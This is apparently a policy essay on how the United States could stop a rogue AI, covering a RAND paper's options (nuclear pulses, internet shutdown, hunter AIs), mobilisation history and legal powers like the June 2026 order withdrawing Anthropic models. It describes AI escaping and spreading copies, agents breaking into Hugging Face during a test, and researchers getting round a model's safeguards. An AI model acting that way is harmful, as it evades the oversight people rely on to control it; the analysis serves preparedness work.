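There may be few occasions to bomb a data centre. Inside the United States or a friendly country, officials could send engineers to turn the machines off, which would preserve the evidence and other customers' data. In China or Russia, an American strike could start a war between nuclear powers. Bombing makes most sense when the site is in a country that can't or won't shut it down and has little ability to retaliate, and when nobody has found copies of the AI elsewhere.

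Bombing data centres may also get harder. The UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities for its next big AI data centre because of the Iranian attacks. Those protections against Iranian drones would also protect an AI from American bombs.

### The worldwide case

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three ways the United States could respond to an AI that had already spread around the world. The options are nuclear explosions at high altitude, a shutdown of the internet and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one, and none of them looks reliable.

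The paper covers only the most extreme incidents. Vermeer assumes that the AI is, or soon will be, spread across the world, and that officials have already established that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat. The paper considers only options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer therefore leaves out isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, and sets aside bombing and high-powered microwave weapons because they would be hard to scale up worldwide.

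The paper's pessimistic findings don't show that fighting an AI in one company's data centre, or in several known ones, would be hopeless. Vermeer thinks that if authorities could identify specific targets, cutting their power would probably be better than a nuclear burst.

### Nuclear bursts

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and other conductors, and these voltages can damage connected equipment. Vermeer focuses on the first and fastest part of the pulse, known as E1, because it does the most harm to electronics.

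At its strongest, this part reaches about 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. That induces about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small components, and longer wires pick up more. Above a certain explosive power, a bigger bomb doesn't make the field much stronger.

The pulse covers a large area but is strong in only a small part of it. The weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up for the pulse to reach full strength on the ground. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the maximum strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of the maximum.

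Vermeer uses that figure for a notional calculation:

1. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land.
2. A tenth of that is 15 million square kilometres.
3. Dividing 15 million by 100,000 gives about 150 bursts.

Covering the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100 bursts. By the same arithmetic, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500. The bursts couldn't all happen at once, because each one ionises the air, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next can work properly.

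Officials could use fewer weapons if they aimed only at data centres, and Vermeer assumes that enough would be available for a fairly short list of targets. But they would then need to know where the AI was running, and if they knew that, they might be able to cut the power instead. The case for a pulse is strongest when they don't know the AI's location, but they would also need the most bursts in that situation.

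Buildings provide a good deal of protection. Metal siding with no windows reduces the field by 20 decibels, or tenfold, so the antenna in the earlier example would pick up about 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry provide less protection, but it is still significant. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse. Large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may be especially well shielded by their construction. Nobody can find out how much equipment would survive in real conditions without setting off a weapon.

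The power grid is probably more vulnerable than the computers, because it has very long cables and a slower part of the pulse can also damage it. Losing the grid would hurt an AI that depended on it, but would also cut off electricity to hospitals, water systems and the people fighting the AI. Data centres with working generators might keep running for a while. Vermeer warns that the attack makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to threaten people more than it harms people's ability to keep responding. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could leave humanity worse off.

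Launching American missiles would also risk nuclear war. Other governments would see them heading towards their territory and, without credible warning, would have good reason to think a first strike had begun. Even friendly nuclear powers might retaliate. The US would need the private channel to Beijing that players wanted in the RAND exercise described by Smith and colleagues, but a Chinese leader might not believe an American president who said the missiles were meant for an AI.

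The United States already has nuclear weapons and missiles, so its existing forces could attempt at least a limited version of this if the weapons' designs were suitable. But it is the most destructive measure Vermeer considers, and no one can know in advance whether it would work.

### Shutting down the internet

Disconnecting the internet is meant to stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep its existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to do it.

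The first uses the Border Gateway Protocol, the system networks use to share which addresses they can reach. A few very large companies, called Tier 1 providers, carry traffic between most other networks. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no official list of these companies, and most are probably outside the United States. The US government would have to control nearly all of them at once, and automatic monitoring might undo the changes. Controlling only the American ones might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, which could help if the AI hadn't yet reached the country.

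There are about 200,000 separately run networks, and a capable AI could also try to get around a block by setting up routes through smaller ones that it controlled.

The second way is to attack the Domain Name System, which turns website names into numerical addresses. At its top level are 13 root servers, which are run by 12 organisations and have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the more manageable option. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day.

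The root servers may be the easiest part of the internet for Washington to shut down, but doing so would be far worse for people than for an AI. People need domain names because they can't remember long strings of numbers, whereas a capable AI could store the numbers and use them directly, so losing the servers might hardly slow it.

The third way is to physically disconnect the internet exchange points, where networks meet, and the undersea cables, which carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, far too many to disconnect quickly, but traffic is concentrated. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of it.

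Disrupting the internet would not shut it down, because satellites, connections within countries and private links between big companies would remain. Some of these companies have their own undersea cables. Disconnecting every exchange by hand would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. American forces could destroy some exchanges and cables, but they probably could not destroy them all without foreign help.

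All three ways might contain an AI, but its copies would still be running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. Microsoft's outage lasted about a day and left most of the internet working. A global shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and the control systems of factories and utilities, possibly for weeks.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software that fights the rogue AI on the machines the AI has taken over. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself as widely as possible and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. It wouldn't need to analyse the rogue AI, but it would have to keep changing itself to survive.

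The other version is a "hunter/killer AI", which would break into infected systems and remove the rogue AI. If it worked, it would do much less damage than a nuclear burst or an internet shutdown. It would need to be able to hack into the same machines, defeat the rogue AI there, and stay under human control.

Vermeer doubts that a hunter AI could be both capable and obedient. The restrictions that keep it under control might leave it too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent. But a government could run the hunter in whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. That advantage could make up for the restrictions, if more computing power does make an AI more effective.

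A built-in kill switch poses a similar choice. It would let people stop digital vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than the other options, though highly speculative. The hacking part has become less speculative since the paper came out. The July break-in at Hugging Face makes it much more plausible that someone could build a capable hunter AI, but it offers little reassurance that people could control one.

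Combining the options might work better than relying on one. In Vermeer's example, AI tools hunt the dangerous AI first, an internet shutdown follows, and nuclear bursts are the last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would probably cut off the tools too. Even so, Vermeer thinks the combination might fail.

### What faster buying would change

If the Pentagon could buy everything in one year instead of 12, most of these obstacles would still be there.

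| Obstacle | Would faster purchasing help? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows where all the copies are | Somewhat; better detection tools would help, but companies and foreign owners hold most of the records |
| Foreign organisations run much of the internet | No; this needs agreements |
| Buildings shield computers from a pulse | No |
| Other nuclear powers might retaliate | No |
| People need the same power and networks as the AI | Somewhat; spares and backup communications would reduce the harm |
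| A hunter AI might lose the fight or escape control | Somewhat; money could pay for computers and testing, but controlling a very capable AI is an unsolved research problem |
| Sites lack reliable shutdown controls | Yes, if someone installs them before the crisis |

Procurement matters most for the last of these. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would build the control into AI chips, so that they would not run without a valid licence. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. Countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree that all such chips should have it.

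The Pentagon's slow purchasing wouldn't be the main obstacle to that plan, since private companies buy most AI chips. Chips already in use would keep working without a licence until their owners replaced them, so the controls would do little good if governments agreed on them only after an AI had escaped.

Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion about planning. The three global options look poor partly because the United States has to carry them out alone and at short notice. If governments and network operators had agreed beforehand on who would disconnect what, they could act together in their own countries and do much less damage. This would not require a new weapon, but diplomats and engineers would have to start work before an emergency had persuaded people it was necessary.

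## How governments mobilise industry and compel companies

People who think the United States would cope with a dangerous AI argue that a government behaves so differently once it recognises an emergency that its ordinary record hardly matters. They rarely claim that the country has prepared well.

### The case for expecting speed

In peacetime, the Pentagon's tests and financial safeguards are often worth the delay. Once people are dying, the delay does more harm than it prevents, and the same officials start signing orders within days. On this view, GAO's 12-year average mainly reflects how long a weapon takes when nobody needs it urgently.

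An AI emergency could also be easier to mobilise for than a war. A few companies control the leading American models, and the data centres and engineers needed for a response already exist. If the response mostly consists of searching records and switching systems off, it would depend more on those companies obeying orders than on them building anything, and they could obey within hours.

Mobilisation usually requires five things. Leaders must recognise the threat, and someone must have the authority to settle disputes between departments. The government must commit money before it knows what will work, so it wastes some. It must also suspend rules that would slow the work. Industry must have factories and workers that can switch to the new job. The United States has met these conditions several times, though each surge began earlier than it appears to have.

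### Liberty ships

In 1940 German submarines were sinking British merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them. In January 1941 President Roosevelt announced an emergency program to build 200 plain cargo ships, the first of the Liberty ships. The first took about eight months to build and was ready at the end of that year. By 1943 American yards averaged about six weeks per ship. They delivered 2,710 ships at roughly $2 million each, or more than $5 billion in total, in the dollars of the time.

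The Maritime Commission, the agency in charge, chose an old-fashioned steam engine for the ships because the Navy needed the factories that made modern turbines, and many ordinary engineering firms could make the older kind. The Navy later took almost the opposite approach when it designed the Zumwalt destroyer.

Frederic Lane, in the official history *Ships for Victory* (1951), traces the program back well before the emergency. Congress created the commission in 1936. By 1938 it had begun a program of about 50 merchant ships a year, and it doubled that rate in 1939 and again in 1940. A British order for 60 similar ships in December 1940 paid for two new yards. The high output of 1942 and 1943 therefore followed four or five years of preparation, and the first delivery still came nearly a year after Roosevelt's announcement.

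In the rush, inexperienced welders joined steel that turned brittle in cold water, so some hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two. The government accepted these failures because getting enough ships mattered more than their quality. It could also draw on far more firms than the Navy can today. Eight yards now build most government ships, and they struggle to find workers.

### Armoured vehicles for Iraq

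The Pentagon was very slow to buy mine-resistant ambush protected vehicles (MRAPs) for Iraq, and then bought them very fast. Roadside bombs were killing troops in Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast. MRAPs have a V-shaped hull that deflects it. Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 MRAPs in February 2005, but the Marine Corps offices responsible for such requests didn't act on the request. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that officials had known about the threat and the vehicles for years before the insurgency began.

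In January 2007 the Pentagon gave nine companies contracts for mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs). In May Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs his top purchasing priority, and soon afterwards the program received the highest priority rating for scarce materials such as armour steel. Production rose from about 80 vehicles a month in June to more than 1,000 in December. The Pentagon eventually bought more than 27,000, for over $45 billion.

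In 2009, GAO attributed the program's success largely to proven technology, few requirements and plenty of competing manufacturers. Officials also ordered vehicles before they had finished testing them. Many proved too heavy for Afghanistan's bad roads, so the Pentagon had to buy a lighter model.

Reaching mass production took about seven months from Gates's decision. But the Marines had submitted their request 27 months before that decision, and the vehicles were already on sale. In this case recognising the emergency took much longer than responding to it, even though the people asking worked for the Pentagon.

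### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, is the most encouraging example, because the Pentagon ran it jointly with the Department of Health and Human Services and handled much of the contracting and logistics. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years, but the program started in May 2020 and regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December.

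Officials saved time by taking financial risks. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that they chose vaccines that worked in different ways, so that one scientific failure wouldn't rule out all of them. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running. The government had committed well over $10 billion by the end of 2020, before most of the results were in. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* lists six candidates in the program. Three reached the American public within a year, one arrived in 2022 and two never won American approval. The program was still excellent value, but an official who spent money that way on frigates would probably have to justify it to Congress.

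Some shortages persisted despite the funding. The two departments had given priority to 18 supply contracts by December 2020, according to FDAnews. One vaccine factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that, before the pandemic, had normally arrived within a week. The program's original aim was to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

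Again, much of the work predated Warp Speed. Scientists had studied messenger RNA, the basis of the first two vaccines, for decades, and the Pentagon's research agency had funded Moderna in 2013. Moderna started the first human trial of its Covid vaccine in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began.

The organisation dissolved on 31 December 2021, and the health department took over its work, according to Inside Government Contracts (2022). A government facing an AI crisis would have to assemble a new team, probably with few of the same people.

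### Artillery shells

Artillery shells look much easier to make than vaccines. The standard 155-millimetre shell is a steel case full of explosive, and armies have fired similar ones for a century. American plants were making about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. During the war, Ukraine at times fired 6,000 or more a day. The US Army raised its production target several times, ultimately aiming for 100,000 a month by October 2025, and committed about $5 billion to expanding production.

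Output reached 28,000 a month in October 2023 and about 40,000 by mid-2025. The Army had nearly tripled production in three years but was still far short of its target, which it had postponed to 2026.

The Army had money and a familiar design, but few factories to convert, since civilian firms don't make shell cases or military explosives. The United States stopped producing TNT in the 1980s. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in late 2024, but didn't expect it to produce anything until 2028. A Texas factory for metal shell cases opened in May 2024 but struggled to get its production lines working.

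The United States was also not fighting the war itself, so no president gave shells the priority that Gates gave MRAPs. Even that priority might not have helped much with explosives. Missiles ordered since the war with Iran began face similar waits, even though American forces are firing them.

| Effort | Decision to surge | Large deliveries | Time between them | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
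| Liberty ships | January 1941 | 1942 | At least a year | A growing shipbuilding program and new yards |
| MRAPs | May 2007 | December 2007 | Seven months | Finished designs and nine companies under contract |
| Covid-19 vaccines | May 2020 | Early 2021 | Eight or nine months | Decades of research and a trial already under way |
| Artillery shells | 2022 | Short of target in mid-2025 | More than three years | Old plants and little spare capacity |

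Governments seem to be much better at expanding the supply of something that already exists than at creating something new. In an AI emergency they could redirect plenty of computers, engineers and security software, but they wouldn't have shutdown controls that nobody had installed beforehand, or the ready-made plan that players in RAND's exercise believed the country lacked.

### The order of 12 June 2026

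Telling a company to stop doing something requires no factory, and the government has now shown how quickly that can work.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, both using the same underlying system. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their report on this reached the government.

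At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that this took only hours.

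The two sides disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that several weaker models could find them too. It later trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

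On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 19 days after the letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce". The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

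The decision also seems to have been quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Ordinary export licences involve the State, Defense and Energy departments.

This is good evidence for the view that the government would act fast. A civilian department removed two of the world's most capable models from use in an evening, without buying anything or involving the military. However, the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and still controlled the models. This was the easiest version of the confined case, since no AI resisted and nobody at the company tried to hide anything.

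The order was also a poor tool for stopping an AI. It restricted foreigners' access, and led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A similar letter to OpenAI in July might not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running in a research test on OpenAI's own computers. Rozenshtein adds that shutting out foreign employees might have removed some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

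### What the law allows

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but had never sent one this broad.

Its legal basis is uncertain because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The user receives answers, but the model's weights stay on the company's computers. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't.

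The letter also restricted foreigners from every country by relying on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this odd and doubts that a model "releases" its technology by answering a question. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible. No court has ruled on the order, because a legal technology company that sued over it dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

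Legal doubts like these might matter little in the first days of an emergency, because most companies would obey and sue later, and a court would probably take weeks to rule. But an order on weak legal ground gives a reluctant company a reason to hesitate, and even one day's delay could be dangerous if the AI is copying itself.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main law for mobilising industry. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before those of other customers. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The act also allows the government to demand information. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order that used this power to seek reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

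In an AI emergency, the act would help the government claim computing power, spare equipment or security services. It is less suited to turning things off, because Congress designed it to get things made. Its regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer might argue that officials can't make it build a new kind of product. Officials could try using the allocation power to take computers away from a dangerous model, but that use would be legally untested.

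The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations or take control of them in a national emergency. He can do the same to wired networks only in a war or under the threat of one, and the government has to compensate the owners. An internet cable probably counts as a wired network, but a data centre may not.

Under this law, officials in the RAND scenario could plausibly declare a threat of war and take over wired networks while they still suspected China. Once they learned that an AI was acting on nobody's behalf, they would need that control more but have a weaker legal case for keeping it. A president would probably keep control anyway and leave the courts to rule on it later.

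The US government might also use sanctions law, which covers many dealings with foreigners. But Congress excluded "informational materials", which arguably include text generated by an AI model, according to the Harvard Law Review.

Congress could give officials a specific power to order the shutdown of a dangerous AI. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would settle who can give the order when an AI is confined to computers the developer controls, but it would do less about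 copies elsewhere.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The June order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

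On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

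After Anthropic refused, the president told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. American forces were still using Claude when they went to war with Iran the next day. The Pentagon kept discussing a contract with the company and told it "we are very close here".

While the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered the country, other parts of the government wanted the company's newest technology. By April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House was negotiating over how agencies could use Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that it would restrict in June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it.

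The courts have split. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company didn't meet one defence statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. The court read that statute as covering unreliable technology even when the supplier means no harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

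The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that forces can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. A commander doesn't want to find out during a battle that the software won't carry out a lawful task. But 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the legally required review, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

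The dispute shows how much pressure the government can put on an AI company and how long a court case can take. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would probably be at least as cautious in an AI emergency.

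Pressure didn't get the Pentagon what it wanted, though. Anthropic accepted losing its government business rather than drop the two restrictions, but in June it obeyed a legally doubtful order within hours. Ordering a company to withdraw a product seems much easier than making it cooperate on terms it considers wrong. A government hunting a rogue AI would need the developer to obey orders and its engineers to help willingly, and months of threats and lawsuits would probably make that help harder to get.

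The California ruling also confirms that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it runs on a national security system. If the military's copies became dangerous, the Pentagon would need its own way to shut them down and people who know when to do it.

### Could the government take control?

Some people think that the government already has most of the legal power it needs. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argues roughly as follows:

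1. Governments care intensely about national security, and artificial general intelligence would affect it more than almost any earlier technology.
2. Evidence of this will accumulate before such an AI arrives, and security officials will probably notice before most politicians do.
3. Broad laws on militarily useful technology already let the government threaten AI companies with legal action.
4. Officials could therefore start by informally watching the leading companies, and take more control as the danger became clearer.
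5. In a crisis they would quickly make new laws and orders wherever the old ones fell short.

The essay imagines a couple of officials visiting each AI company and politely asking to follow its progress. The company would probably agree, knowing that a refusal could bring something worse. This seems realistic. By summer 2026 the government was getting early access to new models under a framework it calls voluntary, though the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary "in name only".

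The legal part of the argument had less support when the essay appeared. Its author admits having no legal expertise and took much of the list of relevant statutes from AI chatbots. But the list included export controls and the Defense Production Act, the two powers the administration used or threatened to use against Anthropic the following year. The June order strongly supports the claim that officials can get a company to comply without a perfect legal theory.

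This is weaker evidence that governments would control a dangerous AI. In June the government's reported concern was that people would misuse the models for hacking. The essay is mainly about whether governments would take charge of a valuable technology and keep it from spreading, and they could strongly want to do that while paying little attention to an AI that might escape. Government control might even raise the risk, because according to the essay it could make the race with China more hostile and push both sides to use powerful systems before they are safe.

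The author also says that nobody knows whether governments would act in time. The US failed to control cryptography because the knowledge spread too widely, whereas nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need rare materials and large facilities. Training the most advanced AI is more like nuclear technology because it still takes enormous data centres, but a finished model can be copied much like cryptographic software.

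### Warning, agreement and time

Mobilisation starts when leaders recognise the threat, and in the earlier cases they had a great deal of warning. Roosevelt had watched more than a year of war in Europe before he announced the emergency ship program. The Marines had been asking for MRAPs for over two years. Covid-19 came with only months of warning, but hospitals were filling up by the time Warp Speed began. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until the attack was over.

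Agreeing on the threat might be even harder. Almost nobody doubted that submarines were sinking ships or that bombs were destroying Humvees. But in June the government and Anthropic took more than two weeks to resolve a dispute over whether one report described a dangerous flaw, even though the models were switched off and both sides were keen to settle the matter. If an AI attack looked like the work of a foreign state, or the developer insisted that its model was behaving normally, officials could argue for at least as long while the damage continued.

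The June order shows that a government can act without agreement. Officials were willing to risk being wrong when most of the harm would fall on one company and its customers. Shutting down a cloud region that serves hospitals and banks would be a far harder decision, and officials who remember being wrong in a smaller case might be more hesitant.

Which powers are useful depends on how much time the government has. The fastest industrial surge described here took seven months to deliver in quantity, while the June order took hours. If the AI is still confined, an early order to its developer could be enough. If it has spread, officials would need to issue orders to many companies. They would have little power over foreign firms with data centres abroad, so if copies were running worldwide, US orders would not reach most of them.

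The government would fare much better in a longer crisis. Once written, software can be distributed much faster than ships or shells can be built, so an AI mobilisation might well be faster than past ones. That would help a country still holding out against an AI, but would do very little for one that had lost control of its networks in the first week.

The government can begin mobilising industry before a catastrophe. American merchant shipbuilding grew for years before the United States entered the Second World War, partly because leaders treated other countries' emergencies as a warning. The break-in at Hugging Face could serve as a similar warning. More than four months later, the response includes a bill in Congress, some hiring at CISA and a task force due to report by early February.
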